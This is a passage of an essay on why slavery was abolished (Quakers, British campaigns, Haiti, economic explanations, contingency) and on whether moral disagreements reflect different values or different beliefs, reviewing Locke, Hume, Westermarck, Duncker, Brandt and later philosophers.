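These writers were free men, and when historians say that a slave society accepted slavery, they usually mean that people like these writers did. In 1789 about nine in ten inhabitants of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, were slaves, so it would be very strange to say that the colony's people approved of slavery.

Few of those people left written opinions, but many slaves resisted. In his interview with Wiblin, Christopher Brown says that they escaped, killed their masters and founded independent settlements in the backcountry. Masters in the Americas punished defiance by cutting off arms or ears or severing hamstrings. Brown finds it extraordinary that there were any rebellions at all under such terror. Slaves' obedience under these conditions is no evidence of approval, just as the French serf's was not.

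In August 1791 slaves rebelled in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas. France accepted their freedom and abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794. Napoleon sent an army to regain control in 1802 and restored slavery elsewhere in the French empire, but the rebels defeated his troops and declared independence as Haiti in 1804. Earlier rebels had won freedom for themselves or their communities, but none had ended slavery across a whole country.

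People who hated being enslaved did not necessarily oppose slavery in general. Brown mentions a group of West African princes, some of them prominent slave traders, whom other traders captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually got home by way of England and immediately went back to selling people. Communities of escaped slaves in Jamaica signed treaties in 1739 that secured their own freedom and obliged them to return later runaways. These communities may have agreed because they had no better way to survive, but the princes did not need to sell people to survive.

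Almost everyone probably wanted not to be a slave, but for much of history people were still willing to enslave others. The judgement that nobody should be a slave was rare before the eighteenth century. Enslaved people had good reason to reach it before their masters did, but we can't tell how many enslaved people did.

### From the Quakers to Mauritania

Christopher Brown says in Wiblin's interview that the Society of Friends, or Quakers, was the first community to question slaveholding consistently. They began discussing it in the 1680s, when many Quakers owned or traded slaves. Dissenters argued from values that Quakers already claimed to hold. They objected that slavery required violence, although Quakers were pacifists, and that it made masters rich and proud when Quakers were supposed to live simply and humbly. The Society had no priesthood that could declare such opinions unorthodox,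 so the dissenters went on speaking. By the 1770s Quakers were expelling members who refused to give up their slaves.

The Quakers' turn against slavery is the best example in history of people being persuaded by argument to change their minds against their own interests, but it did not happen everywhere. Barbados had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but its sugar economy depended on slaves, and other Quakers there quickly silenced the few who objected. In Pennsylvania and New England, slaves were usually between 5 and 10 percent of the population and did the same work as poor white people, so people could oppose slavery without threatening the whole society. The Quakers of Barbados and Pennsylvania had the same faith and could hear the same arguments. The most obvious difference between them was how much they stood to lose by giving up slavery.

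In the Somerset case of 1772, an English court ruled that a master could not ship a slave out of the country by force. Many people concluded that English law did not recognise slavery, and began to contrast free England with slaveholding America. During the American Revolution each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery. After Britain lost the war, some members of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with their empire, and a few Quakers and Anglicans saw an opportunity. Thomas Clarkson, who according to Brown was the first to think of a national public campaign against the slave trade, made it his life's work from the 1780s. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that most Britons who had thought about the trade before then believed it could not be changed, and that nobody could have predicted how fast the movement would spread.

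The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Both laws passed after political changes that had little to do with slavery. A short-lived ministry that took office in 1806 happened to include several opponents of the trade, and the Reform Act of 1832 brought in new members of Parliament who owed nothing to the slaveholders.

| Year | Country | How legal slavery ended |
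|---|---|---|
| 1804 | Haiti | Slaves won a revolution and independence |
| 1833 | Britain | Parliament freed slaves in most colonies and paid their owners |
| 1848 | France | A revolutionary government abolished slavery for the second time |
| 1865 | United States | The Union won a civil war and amended the constitution |
| 1888 | Brazil | Parliament passed a law without compensation, as slaves were leaving the plantations in large numbers |
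| 1962 | Saudi Arabia | The government issued a decree under foreign pressure |
| 1981 | Mauritania | The military government issued a decree, and slaveholding became a crime only in 2007 |

The American amendment made an exception for forced labour as punishment for a crime, as HuffPost Greece's *Trafficking* points out.

Some of these countries abolished slavery because a stronger power insisted on it. Britain used its navy and its treaties to make other states give up the slave trade, and European governments later cited the suppression of slavery as a reason to conquer much of Africa. Abolition under such pressure is not independent evidence against slavery, just as the Wari' practice of burial is not independent evidence for burial.

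### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change led to both British abolition laws. In his account, profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's industrialisation, but the West Indian colonies then declined, and the new industrialists had no use for an expensive sugar monopoly. Williams was attacking an older, flattering story in which Britain freed the slaves because it loved liberty.

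Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) replied that the decline came only after the abolition of the slave trade. It used trade figures to show that the West Indies were at least as important to British commerce in the years before 1807 as they had been before the American Revolution. If Drescher is right, Parliament damaged a thriving business. Most historians have accepted his dating, and slaveholders' behaviour supports it. Christopher Brown told Wiblin that he knew of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that had stopped of their own accord.

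The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. The estimate includes indirect losses to the economy, so it depends on assumptions about how British trade would have developed without the campaign. But even if the cost was much lower, the campaign would be hard to explain as a search for profit.

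The cost to the nation was high, but individual Britons did not necessarily make great sacrifices. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade, and Brown observes that signing was easy for someone in Nottingham who owned no slaves and knew nobody who did. The costs were spread over the whole population and many decades, so few signers could have noticed their share. Slaveholders would have noticed their losses, but they received £20 million in compensation from the government in 1833. Their former slaves received nothing, and most had to keep working for them for several years as unpaid "apprentices".

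Economic interest therefore explains why planters resisted abolition and why the English public, with less money at stake, could listen to the case for it, but not why anyone began to campaign or why Parliament acted while the business was still profitable. Brown also warns against attributing abolition entirely to ideals. In his view, it had to seem useful to powerful people before it could succeed. Opposing slavery became a way for Britons to show that they and their country were virtuous.

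### Could slavery have lasted?

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses Brown's research to argue that abolition might never have happened. He asks whether it resembles the use of electricity, which was more or less bound to spread once people had the idea, or the wearing of neckties, which has spread almost everywhere but could easily not have. This is hard to tell because abolition happened in essentially a single wave that went round the world, and we have no second, isolated world in which to see whether it would happen again.

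Brown thinks that abolition was very unlikely as of the mid-eighteenth century, though he told Wiblin that nobody can prove this either way. Slavery was profitable and ancient, and before then no political elite in western Europe or the Americas had debated whether it should continue. He thinks the least likely step was the formation of an organised movement. Legislation became far more likely once the movement existed, in his view, because campaigners could keep trying, as they did in Britain for about fifty years, until the politics happened to favour them.

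One can argue against MacAskill from several of Brown's own facts. Evangelical preachers in the 1730s and 1740s began to resent planters who would not let slaves hear the gospel, and Brown accepts that they might have provided a route to abolition that did not depend on the Quakers. More people were also gaining the vote in many countries, which weakened the small groups that profited from slavery. Slaves never stopped resisting, and Haiti became free without waiting for the British Parliament, although the French Revolution had first thrown the colony's rulers into disorder.

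Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for singling out the early Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay but never mentioning Toussaint Louverture, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, John Brown or Lincoln. It also criticizes him for writing as if moral change ended slavery, when revolution, war and payments to slaveowners did much to end it. This criticism also bears on how contingent abolition was. A few early deaths might have prevented abolition if it depended on a few unusual persuaders, but they would have mattered much less if it depended on millions of people who wanted to be free.

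However, a wish for freedom had existed for thousands of years without ending slavery. Industrialisation does not seem to have made forced labour impossible either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used millions of forced labourers in industrial economies. Those who think abolition was inevitable have to explain what changed, and the spread of voting rights is probably their best explanation. But a wide franchise does not protect the people it excludes. In the American South, white men voted in large numbers for politicians who defended slavery.

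There is good evidence that abolition could have come at a different time and by a different route. Without the American Revolution or Clarkson, Britain might easily have kept the slave trade for another generation. The evidence is much weaker for MacAskill's claim that slavery might still be legal and widespread today, because that would require every other route to abolition to have failed for more than two centuries.

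### What worldwide agreement shows

Hardly anyone now defends slavery in public. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer takes this as part of the evidence for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He points out that over several centuries societies have moved in the same direction on many questions, including slavery, torture, execution, war and votes for women. He calls this direction liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting each person's dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

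Huemer argues, by inference to the best explanation, that people have become more liberal because liberalism is correct and they are gradually recognising it. If there were no moral truth, he would expect cultures to drift in different directions. He adds that biological evolution is too slow to have produced the change, and that if each reform had a separate cultural explanation, their common direction would be a large coincidence.

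*Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) explains the change without relying on moral truth. Cofnas argues that most people dislike being at the mercy of the powerful, so majorities demand protection whenever they have the strength. Nomadic foragers did so long ago, and he says every such group on record stops adult men from giving orders to one another. Farming later supported large populations under rulers with armies, which made resistance much harder. On this view, the growth of liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement, and it moves in one direction because people everywhere object to much the same treatment.

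Self-interest explains why the enslaved opposed slavery, and one group's success can encourage another. In 1780 a slave in Massachusetts called Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries, if they had recognised a moral truth, had not extended their principle to slaves from the start. He thinks they were only looking after themselves.

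Cofnas uses empathy to explain why people with nothing to gain also opposed slavery. People tend to feel for those they meet, and they become more sensitive to violence as they see less of it. Some slaveholders formed bonds with their slaves, and George Washington's will provided for his slaves to be freed after his wife's death. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved Africans, and many readers turned against slavery. Cofnas argues that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for kin and cooperate with partners, so we can explain it fully without supposing that it detects moral facts.

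Contact is the weakest part of this explanation. Planters met slaves every day, yet they were slavery's most determined defenders. Condemnation was closest to unanimous in England, where few people had ever met a slave. Empathy may well have moved the readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, but most of them lived far from any plantation. Empathy seems to have influenced people mainly when it didn't conflict with their self-interest.

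A realist can also use that pattern. People judge badly when they have money at stake, in science as well as in morals, so we would expect those without a stake in slavery to be the first to see that it was wrong. This also gives an answer to Cofnas's question about the American revolutionaries, who could recognise a principle and still fail to apply it where it would cost them their property. An opponent of realism will say that the English simply condemned what cost them little to condemn. Both sides predict the same behaviour, and Cofnas concludes that convergence alone supports neither realism nor its denial.

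Huemer's argument has another weakness in the case of slavery. It depends on many societies reaching the same view independently, but much of the agreement spread from a few countries through treaties, conquest and imitation. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, whose account Cofnas discusses, thinks that societies which trade and communicate tend to adopt a common outlook whatever its content, and that this outlook is now fairly liberal partly by accident. Cofnas disagrees, because he sees pressure towards liberalism inside every society. The case of Haiti supports Cofnas's view, since the slaves there did not learn from the British that they should be free.

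### What changed

False beliefs about slaves do not seem to have been the main support of slavery. Some defenders did rely on them, as in Aristotle's theory of natural slaves and later racial doctrines. But Roman lawyers thought slavery was contrary to nature and still kept slaves. The Catholic Church taught that Africans had souls to save and should be baptized, yet the Jesuits were the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas. Better information about slaves would not have persuaded any of these people. Such beliefs probably mattered more to the public in the nineteenth century. Stowe took care to portray slaves as harmless, presumably because some white readers feared them.

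The clearest change was in moral scope, meaning whom moral rules protect. Greeks, Christians and Muslims already had rules against enslaving their own people, or strong objections to it, and abolitionists extended the same protection to everyone. We would expect this if scope had been the main difference, because people already accepted that slavery was bad for the slave and reformers had to persuade them to care about slaves they would never meet.

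Scope doesn't explain everything, however. People who saw slavery as a misfortune that could happen to anyone could pity a slave as one of their own and still see no injustice in the institution. To become abolitionists, they had to come to see slavery as a wrong that a society has a duty to end. That is a change in values, although they could have derived the new value from ones they already held, as the Quakers did.

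People also came to value opposition to slavery for its own sake. The first Quaker campaigners concluded from other principles that slavery was wrong, and many Britons later came to see opposing it as part of being a decent person. Most people today recoil from slavery without having to reason about it. This looks like an acquired incentive, similar to the Wari' elders' horror of burial, and it may be one reason why nobody has managed to make slavery respectable again.

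Interests changed less than any of these. Slaves had always wanted to be free, and until abolition most owners still wanted to keep them. But the balance of power between them shifted, through revolution in Haiti, war in the United States and elections in Britain.

Forced labour has continued despite laws against it. The latest global estimate, from 2022, is by the International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the human rights group Walk Free. Walk Free's *Global findings* puts the number of people in modern slavery, including forced marriage, at 49.6 million on any given day in 2021. Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million* puts forced labour alone at 27.6 million, 2.7 million more than in 2016. Population growth explains part of the increase, but the rate of forced labour also rose slightly, from 3.4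 people per thousand to about 3.5.

The Atlantic slave trade put about 12.5 million Africans on ships over more than three centuries. More than twice that many people were in forced labour on a single day in 2021, though they made up a far smaller share of the world's population than slaves did of the population of Rome or Saint-Domingue. No state now upholds a legal right to own these workers, and those who exploit them generally have to hide it or call it something else.

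## Different values or different beliefs, the debate from 1690 to the present

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued against the view, held by many writers of his time, that God had stamped certain moral principles on every human mind. If that were true, he argued, everyone would accept those principles, but there is no moral rule that everyone accepts. He had read of nations that left unwanted infants in the fields to die, and of places where people killed or abandoned their parents without remorse once the parents reached a certain age. The Tupinambá, he says, thought they could earn paradise by taking revenge and eating a great many of their enemies.

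People often break rules they know, so a crime does not show that the criminal lacks the principle. Locke accepted this for individuals, but he could not believe that a whole nation would openly reject a rule if every member knew for certain that it was a law. He also noticed that people want reasons even for rules they all accept. A Christian keeps his promises because God requires it, a follower of Thomas Hobbes because the state will punish him otherwise, and an ancient philosopher because he thinks breaking them is beneath human dignity. People may therefore agree on a rule without sharing the value behind it.

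Locke did think that everyone is born desiring happiness and hating misery. He classed both as inclinations rather than knowledge, and they are close to what Rigoli and Lennon call innate incentives. He also thought that reason could discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, so he was not a relativist. His examples came from the kind of travel book that Arens distrusted, but historians have good evidence that Greeks and Romans exposed infants. The practice is strong evidence against an inborn rule that forbids it, but much weaker evidence of what the parents cared about.

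David Hume took up that question in "A Dialogue", which he published with his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* in 1751. A traveller called Palamedes describes a country whose most admired citizen has married his half-sister and helped assassinate his friend and benefactor. He then reveals that he took the details from the lives of celebrated Greeks and Romans. The narrator answers by describing French duels and the French tolerance of adultery as an Athenian would have seen them.

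Hume's narrator compares moral codes to the Rhine and the Rhône, which rise in the same mountains. Gravity moves both rivers, but the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south because the ground slopes differently. He thinks people everywhere admire qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. An Athenian father who killed his newborn would have said he did it out of love, because he thought the poverty the child would inherit was worse than death.

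The father's answer supports Hume less than it seems. Athenian and modern parents may both love their children, but whether poverty is worse than death is not only a question of fact. Two parents could agree on exactly how poor a child would be and still disagree about whether that life would be worth living. Hume also allowed exceptions. He said the Greek philosopher Diogenes and the Christian thinker Pascal led "artificial lives", governed by philosophical or religious enthusiasm, and that nobody could predict what would please or displease such people.

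### Anthropologists and the common mind

Adolf Bastian, a German ship's doctor who became one of the founders of ethnology, brought the idea of a common human mind into science. He thought that people everywhere share a small stock of "elementary ideas", which each people develops into its own "folk ideas", shaped by its surroundings and history. Anthropologists later called this doctrine the psychic unity of mankind. Franz Boas, who had worked under Bastian in Berlin before emigrating to the United States, used it against the theory that some races have inferior minds. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911), he argued that cultural differences come from history, not inborn mental ability. Evolutionary psychologists later supported psychic unity with an argument from genetics.

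The doctrine concerns how minds work, so it is compatible with wide agreement on values or very little. The Finnish philosopher and sociologist Edward Westermarck thought that people everywhere have the same moral emotions, but he denied that moral judgements are objectively true. Westermarck (1932) argues in *Ethical Relativity* that moral disapproval is a form of resentment, related to anger and revenge, and that moral approval is related to gratitude. These feelings become moral when they are impartial, so that a person resents an injury to a stranger as well as to himself. Westermarck thought moral judgements seem objective partly because these emotions are fairly uniform. But he argued that an emotion can't be true or false, and that emotions vary in strength, whereas truth has no degrees.

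Westermarck did not count every difference in moral opinion as evidence for this view. He attributed some differences to external conditions, including those over the killing of old parents and newborn children. He attributed others to beliefs, especially about gods and the afterlife, which he used to explain varying attitudes to human sacrifice, suicide and homosexuality. He agreed that someone who believes in objective moral truth can explain all of these as differences in circumstances or knowledge.

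The differences that remained after this sorting were mostly about moral scope. Westermarck pointed to the gradual extension of the same moral rules to larger groups of people, and to disagreements about how much we should sacrifice for others and how we should treat animals. He thought the range and strength of people's altruistic feelings explained these differences, and that more knowledge would not remove them. The history of slavery mostly supports him, since the main change was in whom people thought the rules protected.

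Ruth Benedict, a student of Boas, thought values varied much more deeply. She argued that the range of possible human motives and interests is too large for any society to use in full, so each culture selects part of it and most of its members adapt to that part. In "Anthropology and the Abnormal" (1934) she called morality a convenient term for socially approved habits. In one of her examples, the sister and niece of a chief of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Canadian Pacific coast, failed to return from a journey, perhaps because their boat had capsized. The chief asked his warriors whether he or someone else should wail. They set out, found seven men and two children asleep, killed them, and, according to the account, felt good afterwards.

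Benedict explains that the Kwakiutl took any death, even an accident, as an insult that a great man had to wipe out. This makes the chief's conduct easier to understand, because many people who would never kill a sleeping child know what it is to want revenge for an insult. But the warriors didn't need to believe that their victims had caused the deaths. Their view of death as an insult doesn't explain why they gave so little weight to the lives of the people they killed.

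Anthropologists tried to turn relativism into policy in 1947. While the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement written mainly by Melville Herskovits, another of Boas's students. The statement argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. It also said that science had found no way to rank cultures, and warned that a declaration based on one culture's values would not apply to all of humanity.

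Other anthropologists objected almost at once. Homer Barnett complained that the board was presenting a moral position as if science supported it. Julian Steward saw that respecting every culture would include respecting those that oppress their own members or conquer their neighbours. To deal with Nazi Germany, the statement suggested that the citizens of such states have underlying values that others can appeal to. Steward thought this abandoned the principle, since it meant judging which parts of a culture deserved respect. The principle also has a logical problem, because if all standards are relative to a culture, then so is the standard that people should respect other cultures. The association later reversed its position, adopting a declaration in support of human rights in 1999.

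In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that religions and cultures throughout the world have recognised the same moral law, which he called the Tao. He added an appendix of quotations from Egyptian, Babylonian, Norse, Chinese, Roman and other sources, under headings such as duties to parents, justice and mercy. The philosopher Carlsmith notes that Lewis meant the quotations to illustrate his claim, not to prove it.

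The quotations would be weak proof in any case. Lewis chose them because they agreed, and they record what moral teachers recommended rather than what people did or felt. He also conceded that all civilisations might have come from a single centre, so he did not treat the texts as independent evidence. An instruction to be just also leaves open who is owed justice, and Aristotle, who praised justice, thought it compatible with slavery.

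Lewis made a better case with a single example in *Mere Christianity* (1952). The English once executed witches and now think it wrong, which a critic might cite against his view. Lewis answers that people stopped because they no longer believe in witches. If we thought that some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and received the power to kill people or drive them mad, he says, we would want them executed. He concludes that giving up the executions was an advance in knowledge, not in morals. A reader who opposes the death penalty for anyone will reject that conclusion, but the loss of the belief clearly explains most of the change.

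### Duncker's condition

Karl Duncker, a German psychologist, turned examples of this kind into a general argument in "Ethical Relativity?" (1939). He belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that people perceive and understand things as parts of a whole situation and not as separate units, and he applied this idea to moral judgement. According to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker asked whether a practice that two groups judge differently has the same meaning for both. If it does, their values differ; otherwise they are judging different things.

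By "situational meaning" Duncker meant the "relevant features of the actual psychological situation with reference to which the subject behaves". These include the person's beliefs and circumstances, and the role the act plays in that person's society. His argument has two steps:

meaning of an act = M(the act, the person's beliefs and circumstances)

value of an act = V(the meaning of the act)

Duncker proposed that V is the same for everyone, so that people who judge an act differently must have understood it differently. To show otherwise, a relativist needs a case in which people understand an act the same way but V differs. A report that one people approves of an act and another condemns it is not enough, because the difference could lie in M, the meaning each people gives the act.

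Duncker's own example is lending money at interest, which the Bible condemns as usury and nearly everyone now accepts. He explains that people in early societies usually borrowed out of desperate need, while under capitalism they borrow to produce something and make a profit. Two loans on the same terms show the contrast (the numbers are invented).

| | Farmer whose harvest has failed | Merchant buying wool |
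|---|---|---|
| Borrows | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Uses the money for | food for his family | wool, which he sells for 15 coins |
| Repays | 12 coins | 12 coins |
| Result after repayment | 2 coins poorer | 3 coins richer |

Someone who lends to a hungry farming family profits from its hunger, while someone who lends to a merchant takes a share of a gain that the loan helped to produce. A person can condemn the first loan and accept the second without any change in values. Duncker therefore holds that the meaning of lending at interest has changed, but that people have always judged each meaning the same way.

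If Duncker is right, people who understand both kinds of loan should distinguish between them, and many do. In the sixteenth century John Calvin defended interest on commercial loans but opposed taking it from the poor. Many people today don't object to a bank's business loans but are disgusted by lenders who charge very high rates to people who have run out of money.

Other parts of the history fit this explanation less well. The medieval Church also condemned interest on commercial loans. In the thirteenth century Pope Gregory IX ruled that a man who lent money to a merchant travelling by sea or going to a fair was a usurer if he took back more than he had lent, even if he had accepted the risk of loss. The pope knew that the merchant wanted the money for trade. But this could still be a difference in belief, because theologians also believed that money was barren and could not earn anything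 by itself.

Deuteronomy forbids Israelites to charge interest to one another but lets them charge foreigners. This looks like a difference in moral scope, but the foreigners may have been mainly traders, in which case the rule roughly separated commercial loans from loans to the needy, as Duncker would expect. We do not know enough about the borrowers to choose between these explanations.

### Killing aged parents

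Philosophers often explain Duncker's idea with a different example, the killing of aged parents. The example is older than Duncker's article. Locke used it to argue against inborn principles, and in 1911 Boas used it to make an argument close to Duncker's. He compared a man who kills an enemy in revenge with a youth who kills his father before the father grows frail, so that the father can live vigorously in the next world. Boas thought their motives differed so much that it made no psychological sense to group the two acts as murder.

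The example later became a standard way to explain what a fundamental disagreement is. The encyclopedia article *Ethical Relativism* uses it to show that one group may approve of the killing and another condemn it without disagreeing fundamentally. The philosopher William Frankena makes the same point in *William Frankena on Relativism*. He says careful descriptive relativists claim that people's basic ethical beliefs differ, not merely the beliefs derived from them. If the children think their parents will forever keep the bodies they die with, both groups may accept the same basic principle, that children should do what is best for their parents.

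Neither philosopher needs the story to be true, because each uses it only to explain a distinction. It needs more support as evidence about real societies. Nineteenth-century visitors to Fiji did report that people there expected to enter the afterlife in the condition in which they died. But Westermarck said the killing of old parents was a practice that depends on external conditions. A band that has to keep moving to find food may be unable to carry someone who can no longer walk, whatever its members believe about the afterlife.

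| Explanation | What the child takes the killing to be | When it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the afterlife | a gift of lasting health | when people give up the belief |
| Hardship | a sad necessity | when food and transport improve |
| Lack of concern for the old | the removal of a burden | when people come to care more, or someone stops them |

The custom looks the same under all three explanations, but only the last involves a difference in values. An anthropologist could look for signs of that difference, for example by finding out whether the parents ask to die, whether rich families also kill their old people, and whether the children mourn.

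### Asch and the direction of cause

The psychologist Solomon Asch developed Duncker's argument in *Social Psychology* (1952). He called the principle "relational determination", because the meaning and value of an act depend on its relation to its context. Asch thought that relativists and absolutists make the same mistake. An absolutist says that killing a parent is always wrong, and a relativist says that it is right in one society and wrong in another, but both assume that the act has the same meaning in every context.

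Asch had some experimental evidence that meanings shift. In a study he published in 1940, students ranked professions by qualities such as intelligence, after he told them how other students had supposedly ranked the same professions. Those who heard that their fellow students thought highly of politics ranked it much higher than those who heard the opposite. When Asch asked what they had been thinking of, the first group mentioned statesmen and the second corrupt city party bosses. He concluded that the students had been judging different things, not changing their opinion of the same thing.

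Ragsdale found something similar when he had people rank words such as "equality" by importance, using a standard psychological questionnaire. He also asked what they took the words to mean, and people who ranked equality first defined it very differently from people who ranked it last.

These results support Duncker's claim that differences in meaning accompany differences in value, but they do not show which causes which. Asch's students heard the verdict on politics before they pictured a politician, so the verdict may have led them to picture one who fit it. Someone may define equality as enforced sameness because he already dislikes it. Slaveholders who described slaves as incapable of freedom may also have fitted their belief to their values. In such cases, correcting the person's understanding of the situation might change little, because he would soon find another belief that suited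 his values.

### Brandt among the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt saw that existing anthropology could not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he complained that ethnographers seldom recorded how much of a moral disagreement came from differing beliefs about religion or other non-moral facts. He therefore interviewed the Hopi, a farming people of northern Arizona, and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Some of the Hopi were puzzled by the interviews and remarked on his "hard questions".

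Brandt thought the Hopi objected much less than white Americans to causing animals pain. Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One man told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected.

He then looked for a belief that would explain the difference. He considered whether the Hopi thought that animals felt no pain, or that animals would be rewarded after death for their suffering, and found that they believed neither. In *Ethical Theory* (1959) he wrote that he had tried every means he could think of to find such a belief. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans probably did differ in at least one basic moral principle, though he admitted that the case was not closed.

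Brandt's result is the best single piece of evidence against Duncker, because he knew what Duncker's argument required and looked for it. But he was less careful about the American side of the comparison. He compared the Hopi with what he took to be typical opinion in suburban Philadelphia, and especially with his own feelings. Many white Americans in the 1950s hunted for sport or let their sons shoot at birds. The difference he found may have been as much between a suburban philosopher and people who live close to animals as between two cultures.

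The disagreement is also about moral scope. The Hopi gave less weight to the suffering of birds, but Brandt did not find that they were indifferent to suffering in general. Westermarck expected this kind of difference to remain when people agree on the facts. Another philosopher, John Ladd, published similar fieldwork on the Navaho in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* describes his conclusions about the difficulties posed by disagreement as somewhat more optimistic than Brandt's, though perhaps not radically opposed to them.

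### Moody-Adams against Doris and Plakias

Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), used Duncker's idea to question Brandt's findings. She argued that every institution, statement and action has a meaning specific to its culture, so we can never be certain that people from two cultures are disagreeing about the same thing. A Hopi parent watching a child with a bird might see something Brandt did not ask about. She thought that anyone trying to prove a fundamental disagreement between cultures faces an "insuperable" difficulty of method.

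John Doris and Alexandra Plakias defended the use of such evidence in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Doris and his co-authors reply that if observation and interviews can't establish what people in another culture mean, they can't show that two cultures agree either. Moody-Adams's doubt would then leave the question open rather than support the view that people share their basic values. Doris and his co-authors also consider the doubt excessive, and recommend judging each study by what its researchers did.

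Much of this dispute comes down to how likely a good interviewer is to discover a hidden belief if there is one. Suppose we start by giving even odds that the Hopi had some unreported belief that would explain their attitude (all these numbers are invented). If a search like Brandt's would find such a belief 80 percent of the time, then his failure to find one should lower the probability from 50 percent to about 17 percent:

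(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17

If such a search would succeed only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 47 percent, and we have learned almost nothing from Brandt's work. Moody-Adams's view is closer to this estimate, and Doris and Plakias's is closer to the first. A fairly high estimate is reasonable for the beliefs Brandt asked about directly, such as whether birds feel pain, and a lower one for any that neither he nor the Hopi thought to mention.

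Doris and Plakias preferred an example from within the United States, because people in one country share more of their circumstances and beliefs. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had argued that white men in the American South belong to a "culture of honour", in which a man must answer an insult or lose his reputation. They traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where thieves could easily drive off a man's animals and no police would stop them, so seeming dangerous helped a man protect his herd.

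In one study, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from an imaginary job applicant with a criminal conviction. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In others he had stolen cars when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer but not to the thief. One southerner wrote that almost anyone could have ended up in the killer's situation.

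In a laboratory study, a man bumped into some male students in a corridor and called them an obscene name. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about twice as much in insulted southerners as in southerners who weren't insulted. The insult made hardly any difference in northerners.

The corridor experiment is poor evidence against Duncker. Observers judged that most of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, which suggests that they took the incident as a joke or a stranger's bad temper, while many southerners took it as a challenge. The letters are better evidence, since every employer read the same facts. Even so, a northerner may have thought the applicant could simply walk away, while a southerner may have thought that doing so would disgrace him for good, and both could be right about their own region.

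Defenders of moral realism have replied that the two sides might agree if they had better information or reflected more. Doris and his co-authors doubt that any fact would bring agreement, since northerners and southerners already agree that the applicant was provoked. They add that the attitudes have persisted even though herding has almost disappeared from the South and police are now available. So different circumstances no longer seem to explain the difference, as different slopes explain the courses of Hume's two rivers. Habits of upbringing may have preserved it after its original cause disappeared, in which case honour has become an acquired incentive.

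The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports that Doris and his colleagues describe their conclusion as tentative. It adds that philosophers haven't agreed on what counts as enough reflection, or on whether emotion makes a moral judgement less reliable. Until they do, nobody can say with confidence how much disagreement would remain under ideal conditions.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that Nisbett and Cohen's data show only that one group disapproves of the violence more strongly than the other. They preferred a study by Hauser and Linda Abarbanell of rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Unlike nearby urban Maya and Western internet users, these villagers did not judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to let the same harm happen by doing nothing. This is a stronger case because the outcomes were the same and the researchers could vary one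 feature at a time. But a defender of Duncker can still ask whether villagers, who know and depend on one another, see standing by as doing nothing.

### Whether anyone could prove Duncker wrong

The question about the villagers is reasonable, but someone could ask a similar question after every study. No two people have exactly the same beliefs and circumstances, so a defender of Duncker can always find some difference in meaning and use it to explain the difference in value. If we use his argument this way, no observation can count against it.

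Duncker's claim that people who see the same meaning give it the same value can become true by definition, as the earlier example of the two sisters shows. The sisters agree on every fact about the job and their parents, but one cares more about staying near home. Duncker could say that leaving "means" more to her, but the word would then include how much she cares. He would only have moved the difference from V into M and called it a difference in understanding.

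Words such as "insult" and "challenge" describe an act and judge it at the same time, so when people disagree about whether an act was an insult, it is hard to say whether they disagree about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this does not help those who want to trace moral disagreement to factual disagreement, because they need to separate the two.

To test Duncker's claim, we must describe the act's meaning in terms that both sides accept and that neither praise nor condemn the act, and say beforehand which belief or circumstance is supposed to explain the judgement. If children kill their parents only because they believe this gives the parents a healthy afterlife, those who lose the belief should soon come to see the killing as wrong. Believers should also refuse to kill a parent who is already too frail to benefit. If people still approve of the killing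 in either case, that explanation has failed. A defender may propose a different belief, but must then find evidence that the people concerned hold it.

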